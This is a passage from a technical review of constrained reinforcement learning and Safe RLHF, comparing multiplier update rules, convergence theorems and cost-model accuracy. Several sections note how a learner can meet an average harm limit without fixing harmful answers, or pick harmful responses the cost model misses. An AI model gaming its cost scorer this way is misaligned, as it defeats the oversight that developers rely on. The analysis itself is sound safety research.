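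Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. Over the last 100 rounds of training, CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks. PPO with the ordinary multiplier exceeded it on four, and so did PPO with PID, though several of these excesses were below 1. On two tasks that involve steering to a goal, PID was also far behind on reward:

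| Task | CSPO: reward, cost | Ordinary: reward, cost | PID: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8, 23.7 | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.1, 24.0 | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008, 15.5 | 1,841, 24.6 | 2,798, 24.2 |

On HalfCheetah, a running task, PID earned much more reward than CSPO and stayed within the limit. The ranking of update rules evidently depends on the task, so a developer can't assume that a newer controller will do better on a new one. CSPO also needs a reliable estimate of the cost gradient, which is hard to get when violations are rare or sudden. Belouadah and colleagues used a different α for the running and steering tasks.

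### A limit on the average or in every state

All the controllers above enforce a limit on expected total cost, which only loosely constrains the worst episodes. On a car navigation task in *Saute RL*, training with PID had a lower mean cost than training with the ordinary multiplier (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher cost at the 99th percentile (83 against 64). The paper's method, which makes the remaining cost budget part of the agent's state, had a mean cost of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of 0. Its task score was within one standard deviation of the others.

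Tightening the limit on average violations can sometimes give a stronger guarantee. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) defines a safe policy as one that stays inside a safe region for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and δ is 5%. Limiting the agent to an average of 5% of steps outside the region is far too weak, because it could still leave for five steps in every episode. If the average is at most 0.05%, the chances of being outside at each of the 100 steps sum to at most 5%, so the chance of leaving at all is also at most 5%. The primal-dual loop can enforce this stricter limit unchanged. However, the limit gets tighter as episodes get longer, and it may be impossible for any policy to meet. For tasks without a fixed end, the guarantee lasts only up to a chosen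 time.

A more direct approach gives every state its own limit and its own multiplier. With one multiplier for all states, a violation carries the same penalty on an open road as beside a cliff, which can make the learner too cautious on the road and too bold near the cliff. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that takes a state x and outputs its multiplier λ(x). Earlier networks of this kind oscillated even more than single multipliers. When such a network raises the multiplier near a hazard, it tends to raise it for nearby safe states too, and when the policy stops visiting a hazard, the network can lose the high multiplier it had learned there.

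Their method, ALaM, makes two changes. It adds a squared penalty with weight ρ, as in the augmented Lagrangian that Boero and colleagues used for classifiers, so the learner feels a violation before the multiplier has caught up. It also trains the network by regression towards the target

max(0, λ(x) + ρ · F(x))

where F(x) is the discounted total of future violations from state x. On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost among the methods tested, which included PID and an earlier multiplier network. In one navigation task, the learned multipliers around an obstacle rose with the agent's speed, which makes sense because a faster agent needs more room to brake.

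ALaM's proof is further from practice than the zero-gap theorem. It assumes that reward is concave and future cost convex in the policy itself, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain that the switch from policies to occupation measures is hard to extend to infinitely many limits. The experiments relax the limit from F(x) ≤ 0 to F(x) ≤ 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.99, a single unsafe step with a cost of 1 satisfies the relaxed limit if it is at least 230 steps away. Because the network learns from states the agent has visited, its multipliers for rare states are largely extrapolated.

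### Safety during training and after it

A real robot can't crash a thousand times while it learns, as a simulated one can. Stooke and colleagues therefore define the problem more strictly than a standard CMDP does: every policy during training should respect the limit, not just the final one. The usual convergence proofs don't guarantee this, because they require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, and the learner may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

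None of the update rules comes close to meeting this stricter goal. In the best ADRC result in the table, the policy still exceeds its limit for 29% of training, and the moving target permits early violations by design. Belouadah and colleagues count violations only after the first 30% of training. After that point, recovery took longer where the cost was most sensitive to the policy, because CSPO deliberately takes smaller corrective steps there. For a simulated humanoid, recovery averaged 6.2 rounds in sensitive regions and 2.3 in insensitive ones.

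Good control during training doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will be safe, because that also depends on whether the last round resembles the average. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested trained policies separately on a swimming robot. With ADRC, the violation rate was 14% for PPO and 12% for TRPO. With PID, it was 28% for PPO and 38% for TRPO.

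## Why the last policy can break a limit that the average respects

The standard guarantees for the primal-dual loop cover a mixture of all the policies from training, not the last policy, which developers normally deploy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the theorems that cover the last policy and proves stronger ones.

### The average improves but the policies don't

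In the two-policy game, A costs 4, B costs 0 and the limit is 1. With a starting price of 0 and a step size of 0.2, training goes as follows:

| Round | Price | Policy | Cost | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | A | 4 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.8 | B | 0 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 1.6 | B | 0 | 2.40 |
| 6 | 1.4 | A | 4 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 2.0 | B | 0 | 2.29 |
| 8 | 1.8 | B | 0 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 1.6 | B | 0 | 1.78 |
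| 10 | 1.4 | A | 4 | 2.00 |
| 98 | 1.4 | A | 4 | 1.10 |
| 998 | 1.4 | A | 4 | 1.01 |

The average has to approach the limit because the price keeps a running total of the violations. After T rounds,

price = 0.2 · T · (average cost − 1)

The price never rises above 2, so the average cost exceeds the limit by at most 10/T. But every use of A exceeds the limit by 3, whether in round 6 or round 998. A smaller step size doesn't change this. At 0.02, the learner still alternates between A and B, and the average takes about eight times as long to settle.

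*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of adding up violations. Soft violation lets slack in one round cancel an excess in another, while hard violation counts only the excesses. After 1,000 rounds of this game, the soft violation is 8 and the hard violation is 756. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a slowly growing hard violation gives a guarantee only for the mixture of policies. The final policy could still be one of the rare ones that break the limit.

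Averaging results over several training runs can hide oscillation within a run. When Moskovitz and colleagues averaged the learning curves of their height-limited walker over several runs, training looked stable, but a single run swung between walking normally and lying on the ground.

### Why averaging the parameters doesn't help

A single CMDP policy can match the expected reward and cost of any mixture of policies, so a good last policy exists. In the two-policy game, that policy plays A a quarter of the time.

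Averaging the parameters of past policies doesn't generally produce a policy that matches their average reward and cost. Suppose a policy has one parameter z and plays A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Over the four-round cycle, z is 10 once and −10 three times, so its average is −5. With z = −5, the policy plays A less than 1% of the time and earns 4.04 instead of 5.5. If the limit were 3 and the cycle had three rounds of A and one of B, the average z would be 5, and the averaged policy would have a cost of 3.97, above the limit. Moskovitz and colleagues tried parameter averaging with a small neural network on a two-state task, and it failed to converge.

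### A bonus for randomness

The learner jumps between A and B because a tiny change in price can reverse its best response. Entropy regularisation removes the jump by adding a bonus to the learner's score, equal to τ times the policy's entropy. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and it is highest when all actions are equally likely. With the bonus, the learner's best response at price λ is to play A with probability

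p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(6 − 4λ)/τ))

This probability falls smoothly as the price rises. With τ = 1 and the same step size of 0.2, the game settles within a few rounds:

| Round | Price | Chance of A | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 99.8% | 3.99 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 97.4% | 3.89 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 78.5% | 3.14 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 39.7% | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 29.1% | 1.17 |
| 6 | 1.76 | 26.5% | 1.06 |
| 8 | 1.77 | 25.2% | 1.01 |

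The bonus also makes the best response to each price unique, so the best response to the right price is now the right policy. Lu and colleagues use this property at the end of training, when their algorithm freezes the price and updates the policy a little longer before returning it.

In larger problems, the bonus pulls the policy toward random actions and lowers the reward roughly in proportion to τ. An accurate solution therefore needs a small τ, which makes the learner react sharply to small price changes again. At τ = 0.01, a price that is too low by 0.01 raises the chance of A from 25% to 95% and the expected cost from 1 to 3.8. The auditor must then move the price in much smaller steps. In this game, the last policy settles only if the step size is below about two thirds of τ, so greater accuracy takes many more rounds.

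### Prices that shrink between updates

The auditor's side can be regularised too. A regularised multiplier shrinks slightly at every update:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ) · λ + η · (C(π) − c))

where η is the step size and μ sets the rate of shrinkage. The effect of old errors on the price now fades instead of accumulating. But the price can hold steady only if a small violation offsets the shrinkage, which leaves an excess cost of μλ. With μ = 0.01 and a price of 1.77, the excess is about 0.018. A developer could compensate by setting a slightly stricter limit.

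Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show what this does to the learner's problem. If the auditor always chooses its best regularised price, the learner in effect pays a squared penalty of (excess cost)²/2μ. In the two-policy game with μ = 0.01 and no entropy bonus, the learner maximises

4 + 6p − 50 · (4p − 1)²

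This has a single peak, where the expected cost is 1.015.

An augmented Lagrangian combines a squared penalty with an ordinary linear penalty, whose weight is called the multiplier. This combination removes the leftover violation. Suppose the squared penalty is 5 times the square of the excess over the limit, and the multiplier rises by 10 times the excess after each round. With the multiplier at 0, the learner's best response exceeds the limit by 0.15. The multiplier then rises to 1.5, and the next best response meets the limit exactly. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this approach works for the last policy. However, the learner must come close to its best response in every round, so each multiplier update requires a full training loop.

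### Anticipating the other player

ReLOAD, a method from Moskovitz and colleagues, uses optimistic updates, in which each player doubles its current gradient and subtracts the previous one. This assumes that the latest change will continue. If the penalty weight has just risen from 1.3 to 1.4, the learner trains as though it were 1.5. If the constraint violation has just fallen from 3 to 2, the auditor updates the weight as though the violation were 1.

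A simpler game shows the effect. One player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% a round, or roughly 145-fold over 1,000 rounds. With optimistic steps of the same size, the distance falls to less than 1% of its starting value.

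If only the auditor is optimistic, the learner can keep its standard algorithm. As long as the Lagrange multiplier stays above zero, this is equivalent to PID control with equal proportional and integral gains and no derivative term. But Moskovitz and colleagues prove that in some games the players keep circling the equilibrium when only one of them is optimistic.

ReLOAD's convergence proof assumes that the learner adjusts its occupation measure directly, which turns the CMDP into a linear problem. A deep network can't do this, so ReLOAD applies the optimistic correction to the network's estimates of future reward and cost. It keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both versions on the same data, because gradients from different batches aren't directly comparable.

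### How the theorems compare

Lu and colleagues published their comparison in October 2026. It includes earlier methods by Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2022), Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), and Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024). The target is a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best achievable and whose expected cost exceeds each limit by at most ε. The table shows how the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows as ε shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the policy stores a separate probability for every action in every state:

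| Method | Limits | Growth | Work if ε halves | Coverage assumption? | Nested loops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Several | 1/ε² | 4 times | Yes | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues | One | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | Yes | No |
| Müller and colleagues | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | No | No |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Several | Not specified | Unknown | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | Several | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | Yes | Yes |
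| Lu and colleagues, nested | Several | 1/ε² | 4 times | No | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop | Several | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues, single loop with warm start | Several | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times | No | No |

The coverage assumption requires that an episode can begin in any state, so it fails for a robot that always starts at its charging dock. Like the augmented Lagrangian, the nested methods have the drawback that the learner must nearly finish training before each multiplier update.

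In the single-loop method, the learner makes one policy update per price update. This works because the price moves slowly enough for the policy to keep up. The work grows as 1/ε⁵, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes 32 times as much work, and reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100,000 times as much. Much of the extra work comes from the step size, which must shrink in proportion to ε⁴. Without the regularised multiplier, the work would grow as 1/ε⁷.

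A warm start trains the first policy close to its best response before the price begins to move. From there, each policy update roughly squares the remaining error, which allows larger price steps. Halving ε then multiplies the work by 2³·⁵, or about 11, and going from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies it by about 3,200. With K policy updates per price update, the exponent becomes 2 + 3/2ᴷ, which is 2.75 for two updates and approaches 2 as K grows. The total work also depends on constants such as the length of the planning horizon and the margin by which some policy can meet the limits.

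Lu and colleagues tested the warm-started method on a cliff-walking grid with 21 states and a treasure hunt with 25. It converged faster than five other last-iterate methods and did not oscillate. However, episodes in both tasks started from uniformly random states, so the tests satisfied the coverage assumption that the new theorem does not require.

### Beyond small tables

A table of probabilities is impractical for a robot with a camera. Lu and colleagues extend the 1/ε³·⁵ result to log-linear policies, which score each action with a weighted sum of fixed features and make higher-scoring actions exponentially more likely. The features must represent the value of every action to within an error proportional to ε⁴, so halving the target error requires features that are 16 times as accurate. The earlier augmented Lagrangian theorem required an error proportional to ε¹⁶, so halving the target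 error required features that were 65,536 times as accurate.

Montenegro and colleagues cover a broader class of policies, with continuous states and actions and several limits. Their theorem assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that a policy can have a small gradient only if it is close to the best one. Deep networks may not have this property. They also analyze training with random actions and then switching the randomness off for deployment. Under further conditions, training converges to the best deterministic policy. In the two-policy game, that would be B, which is safe but earns 4 instead of 5.5.

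All these results concern measured, expected cost. They address the gap between average play and the deployed model, which is V₁ − V₀ in the five-part accounting of violations. They don't help if the cost function leaves out some kinds of harm or if the deployment environment differs from training.

### Learning in an unknown environment

The main theorems of Lu and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the exact value of each action under its current policy. In an unknown environment, the learner has to estimate these values from episodes and explore enough to make the estimates reliable. Tran and colleagues addressed this problem in September 2026. They regularise both players and add a bonus to the estimated value of actions the learner has rarely tried.

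For tabular policies, the number of episodes their method needs to reach error ε grows as 1/ε⁶ if the learner reuses all its past data, and as 1/ε¹⁰ if it collects a fresh batch for every update. The closest earlier analysis, by Müller and colleagues, gives 1/ε¹⁴. Halving the error therefore takes 64, 1,024 or 16,384 times as many episodes, respectively. No method can do better than 1/ε², which means four times as many. Most of the improvement comes from a tighter bound on the Lagrange multiplier. The earlier proof had to raise the multiplier's cap as ε shrank, while the new one keeps the cap fixed and can use stronger regularisation.

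The theorem extends to large state spaces with log-linear policies, but if these policies can't represent the ideal updates, some error remains however many episodes the learner collects. This remaining error is proportional to the cube root of the representation error, so halving it requires reducing the representation error by a factor of eight.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on an artificial task with ten states, six actions and a limit of 2.14. They measured how much each policy's distance from the limit varied late in training, using the width of the middle 80% of values:

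| Data | Regularised | Not regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh batch for each update | 0.0027 | 0.2234 |
| All past episodes | 0.0068 | 0.1790 |

These are medians over 30 runs. Without regularisation, the swings were about a tenth of the limit. The fresh-batch version used 480 million episodes per run, compared with 15,000 for the version that reused data.

Training can be unsafe even when the final policy is good. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the policies their algorithm returns from those it runs while exploring. For the returned policies, their bound on total soft violation grows as the square root of the number of rounds, K. When they include exploration, the best bound they obtain grows as K^¾. At 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, these bounds are 100 and 1,000.

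### Tests on deep networks

The most detailed deep-network results come from Moskovitz and colleagues, who chose five simulated control tasks on which ordinary training oscillates. They compared agents by weighted reward, which is the task reward minus the violation times an estimate of the optimal price. Each cell in this table gives the weighted reward and then the measured violation, averaged over eight runs:

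| Task and limited quantity | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ReLOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, height | 355, 5.5 | 408, 49.0 | 549, 38.8 |
| Reacher, velocity | 437, 117 | 429, 98 | 938, 210 |
| Walker, velocity | 196, 151 | 300, 150 | 321, 153 |
| Quadruped, torque | −255, 558 | −232, 603 | −137, 615 |
| Humanoid, height | 93, 577 | 40, 484 | 114, 521 |

ReLOAD had the highest weighted reward on all five tasks, although its lead on the humanoid was much smaller than the variation between runs. But its violations were larger than the ordinary method's on four of the tasks. On the reaching task, its violation was nearly twice as large, but its higher task reward more than offset this in the weighted reward. A higher weighted reward therefore doesn't show that an agent obeys the limit more closely. The ordinary method's low violation on the height-limited walker is also less impressive than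 it looks, because an agent lying on the ground satisfies the limit without doing the task.

On the reaching task, ReLOAD got a weighted reward of 938 by applying the optimistic update to the value estimates, compared with 22 when the update was applied directly to the network's parameters. Training with a fixed penalty weight, set to the average that the ordinary agents had learned, was unreliable. It worked fairly well on the reaching task, with a weighted reward of 894, but the humanoid got no task reward at all.

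Some popular benchmarks don't test for this problem. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the limits in one robotics suite were so strict or so loose that agents had little reason to oscillate. The same would happen in the two-policy game with a limit of 0, where B alone would be the right answer, or a limit of 4, where A alone would be.

Lu and colleagues tested a deep-network version of their augmented Lagrangian method on Safety-Gymnasium. It performed about as well as two standard methods for constrained tasks, CPO and PPO with an ordinary multiplier. The new method's last-iterate guarantee doesn't cover deep networks, and the other two methods have no such guarantee for them either.

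## Language models trained under a limit on expected harm

When the learner is a chatbot, the auditor sets the penalty weight using scores from a cost model, which developers train on human judgements of harm. The CMDP is also simpler because the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends after one step.

### Two judgements and one multiplier

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty, which grows as the language model diverges from a reference model, keeps it close to its starting behavior.

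When a model is trained on a single reward, annotators must weigh helpfulness against harm in one choice. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead had annotators rank each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness and below it for harmlessness. Annotators also labeled each response as safe or unsafe, and it counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

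The helpfulness rankings train the reward model R. The harm rankings and safety labels train the cost model C. For a pair in which response w is more harmful than response l, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w · C_w) − log σ(s_l · C_l)

where σ is the sigmoid function and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term puts the two responses in the right order. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, which gives a limit of zero its meaning.

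The original aim was a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is a response and d is a margin the developer chooses. A multiplier that changes during training enforces the limit, as in the primal-dual loop.

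In 2023 they applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of responses harmful. Human ratings also rose by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original model. The multiplier doesn't account for all of this improvement, because each round also brought new preference data and new scoring models, and the last two added prompts from people who had searched for successful attacks. A separate test compared the multiplier, which changes during training, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier.

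### What an average limit allows

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, and 95 of the answers have a harm score of −1 while five have a score of +10. The mean is (−95 + 50) / 100 = −0.45, which meets a limit of 0, so the multiplier falls even though five answers are severely harmful.

A margin of d = 0.5 would turn this into a violation of 0.05. But the learner can remove the violation without changing the five harmful answers, by lowering the cost of the 95 safe answers from −1 to −1.06, perhaps by wording its refusals more firmly. The average also depends on the mix of prompts, and an attacker will choose the five that produce harmful answers.

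*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes a limit on the whole distribution of costs. At every cost level, the trained model may exceed that level no more often than a reference model does. If the reference model's answers have a cost above 5 on 2% of prompts, the model in the example fails, because its answers exceed that cost on 5% of prompts. The test is only as strict as the reference model, and Alpaca-7B would be a lenient one. Some pairs of distributions also cannot be ranked, such as when one model produces fewer mild harms but more severe ones.

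### Finding the multiplier without training the model

The KL penalty has a useful mathematical consequence. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, which this section calls a free distribution, the learner's best response to a price λ is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model, r and c are the reward and cost scores, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, an answer with r = 2 and c = 1 and a refusal with r = 0 and c = −1. The reference model gives each half the time, β is 1 and the limit on expected cost is −0.5.

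| Price λ | Chance of the answer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 1.55 | 25% | −0.50 |
| 2 | 12% | −0.76 |

As with the entropy bonus for CMDPs, each value of the multiplier has exactly one best response, which changes smoothly with the multiplier. Fixing the multiplier at 1.55 would therefore work as well here as adjusting it during training, which is only a way to find that value. Dai and colleagues found that adjusting the multiplier worked better than fixed weights, but this may reflect the coarse grid of weights they tried or the path that training took.

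Expected harm never rises as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ that meets the limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this search without changing the language model's weights. They sample several responses to each of a small set of prompts, calculate how the formula would reweight them, and search for λ using the results. In deployment, the model generates N responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc, a procedure called best-of-N.

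The estimated Lagrange multiplier for the harm limit provably approaches the correct value as the numbers of prompts and samples grow, but the constants are very large. With scores between −1 and 1, β = 1 and a search range from 0 to 2, one error term is about 82,000 divided by the square root of the number of samples per prompt. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 67 trillion samples per prompt.

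Best-of-N also differs from the policy in the formula because it always picks the sample with the highest score. In the example, with a penalty weight of 1.55, it returns the harmful answer only when every sample is harmful. That happens 25% of the time with two samples, which matches the formula by coincidence, and 6% of the time with four. Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated weight as a heuristic for other methods, which adjust each word as the model writes it. Their best-of-N tests on two models with 3 billion parameters were still encouraging, because weights below the estimate broke the limit and weights above it reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

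*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies the same formula with the roles reversed, maximising safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness. In an experiment with two candidate responses per prompt, the shortfall from that minimum fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training data and to zero on the test data, so the limit held on new prompts, though learned models supplied the scores on both sets.

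### Proofs about distributions and proofs about networks

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the formula in reverse. A model's probabilities imply a reward for which that model would be optimal, so a developer can fit the language model to preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) extends this to a cost limit. The method first fits one model to the helpfulness pairs, which gives an implied r. For a given λ, it then fits a second model to the harm pairs. The second model's probabilities imply r − λc, so subtracting this from r and dividing by λ gives the cost. People label a sample of the second model's responses as safe or unsafe, the auditor updates λ from those labels, and the cycle repeats.

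After K rounds, the theorem bounds both the lost reward and the violation by a term that shrinks as 1/√K, plus errors from limited data. The output is a random draw from the K policies, so the guarantee applies to their mixture. The data errors grow with the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a single prompt has more than 10⁹⁰ possible responses of 20 tokens, so no dataset could be large enough to make the bound informative. A second version collects new preference pairs during training, so the original data need not cover the important responses, but the bound still depends on the number of possible prompt-response pairs.

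Du and colleagues leave network parameters to future work. Because repeated human labeling is expensive, their main experiments fix λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a variant updates λ using a cost model released by the Safe RLHF team. The versions with λ fixed at 2 or more beat most rivals on the Safe RLHF test set, but not the third-round Safe RLHF model, when evaluated with other scoring models from the same team.

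In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) apply optimistic updates to both players and prove that the last policy, which is the one developers actually deploy, approaches the optimum at a geometric rate. This means that the bound on the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The theorem applies when the policy can be any probability distribution.

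A corollary covers network parameters, but it guarantees only that the last policy reaches a neighborhood of the optimum. The size of that neighborhood includes a term proportional to ε/p², where ε is the error in each policy update and p is the smallest probability of any response. With 10⁹⁰ possible responses, p is at most 10⁻⁹⁰ because the probabilities sum to one, so ε would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for this term to be small. The proof also treats the set of policies that the network can represent as convex. The stated assumption is only that the set of parameters is convex, which for a neural network doesn't guarantee that the set of policies is convex.

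| Theorem | Policy covered | Output | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Free distribution | Random draw from K policies | Data that cover the possible responses |
| Li and colleagues, main theorem | Free distribution | Last policy | Exact policy updates |
| Li and colleagues, corollary | Network parameters | Last policy, near the optimum | Update errors tiny even beside the rarest response |
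| Chittepu and colleagues | Free distribution | A price for the cost | Enough prompts and samples |

Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version met the limit and scored better on helpfulness and safety. But only the multiplier's update was optimistic, while the policy used a standard algorithm, so the experiment supports a simpler method than the one in the theorem. Moskovitz and colleagues had already shown that making only one player's update optimistic can leave the players circling in some games.

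### A fixed penalty with no reward for slack

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving multiplier with a fixed λ and maximise

J_R − λ · max(0, J_C)

where J_R is the average reward and J_C is the average cost minus the limit. Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, this one disappears once the model is within the limit. In the two-policy game, a learner that plays A with probability p now maximises

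4 + 6p − λ · max(0, 4p − 1)

For every λ above 1.5, the peak is at the correct answer, p = ¼. An advantage over the ordinary penalty is that the developer only needs a high enough weight, rather than an exact one, and gets a single policy instead of an average over rounds.

According to the theorem, if rewards lie between −R and R and λ is at least R/ε, the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof relies on the best policy within the limit scoring at least zero, since a larger violation would bring a penalty above R and a score below zero. But preference comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the best permitted policy could have a negative reward. Suppose R = 1, λ = 1/ε, and the best permitted policy has a reward of −1. Another policy with a reward of 1 that exceeds the limit by 1.5ε scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the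 permitted policy's −1. The bound does hold if λ is at least 2R/ε.

Two other restrictions are harder to fix. The theorem describes the global optimum but does not establish whether training reaches it. It also limits only the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. Their cost scores run from 0 to 1, so with a limit of 0.5, a model whose safe answers score 0.05 and whose harmful answers score 1 could answer 47% of prompts harmfully and still meet the limit. They argue that a Lagrangian method cannot offer a comparable guarantee without averaging, but Li and colleagues prove one for the last policy under different assumptions. The fixed-penalty guarantee therefore differs from the Lagrangian ones but is not clearly stronger.

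The penalty still needs tuning in practice. At λ = 30, every response that Pandit and colleagues plotted was below the safety threshold, but many had low helpfulness scores. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) stayed above the threshold. In theory, raising λ beyond the critical value doesn't change the best policy, so the loss of helpfulness at λ = 30 suggests that training had not found that policy.

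Their guarantee for best-of-N is stronger because it applies to each prompt. If λ is large enough and at least one of the N candidates is within the limit, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. This would help with the five bad prompts in the earlier example, provided the model sometimes answers them safely. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being safe, all ten candidates will be unsafe 11% of the time.

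### How far to trust the cost score

The theorems of Li, Chittepu, Pandit and their colleagues all bound a score from the cost model. Du and colleagues instead bound the cost behind human judgements, assuming that a single cost function and a simple formula generate those judgements. In the five-part accounting of violations, errors in the cost model belong to V₄ − V₃, the gap between what the auditor can express and the intended rule.

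Cost models make many errors. Those from the three rounds of Dai and colleagues correctly classified 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test responses as safe or harmful, and correctly ranked about three quarters of pairs. Accuracy on a test set can also overstate reliability after training. Suppose 50 of 100 candidate responses are harmful, and the cost model flags 45 of them and none of the safe ones. A response drawn at random from the 55 that pass is harmful 9% of the time. But if the five missed responses earn the highest reward, a learner that maximises reward among those 55 will always choose a harmful one.

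Pandit and colleagues compared cost models with human experts. Of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, the Safe RLHF cost model classified 94 as safe, while the experts judged at least 714 safe. Most of the cost model's errors were false alarms, which make a learner too cautious, but the experts judged eight of the 94 unsafe. Pandit and colleagues also trained their own cost model on 2,500 labeled examples, then trained a language model against it. Their cost model classified 898 of 1,000 responses from that language model as safe, and the experts judged 56 of those 898 (6%) unsafe.

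They give two explanations for the false alarms. One is that the cost model reacts to alarming words, and the evidence for this is good. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. On XSTest responses from two language models, the Safe RLHF cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32, while the new cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96.

The other explanation is that rankings outweigh the safety labels as the number of responses grows. In their example, a safe response is ranked as more harmful than another safe response, whose cost is −0.9. With five responses, their calculation gives the first response a cost of +0.1, which wrongly classes it as unsafe. But the calculation uses ten ranking terms and only five label terms, whereas the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes a label term for each response in every comparison. With equal weights, that loss is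 lowest when the first response has a cost of −0.45, which is still safe.

The results also look different when humans judge the responses instead of the cost model. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, the new cost model rated 106 responses from the Certifiable Safe RLHF model as safe, compared with 22 from the Safe RLHF model. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, the Certifiable Safe RLHF model won 677 times on harmlessness and lost 455 times. The two evaluations used different prompts and questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Only the human comparison is independent of the cost model used in training. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together and left measuring their separate effects to future work.

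Chittepu and colleagues found a similar discrepancy. According to a cost model from the Safe RLHF team, best-of-N responses became much less harmful as the penalty on harm rose from zero to its calibrated value. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same responses barely changed. The researchers argue that GPT-4o-mini conflates helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the specialised models. That is plausible, but the higher penalty may also have improved the cost model's score more than the responses themselves. Human labels would help to settle this.

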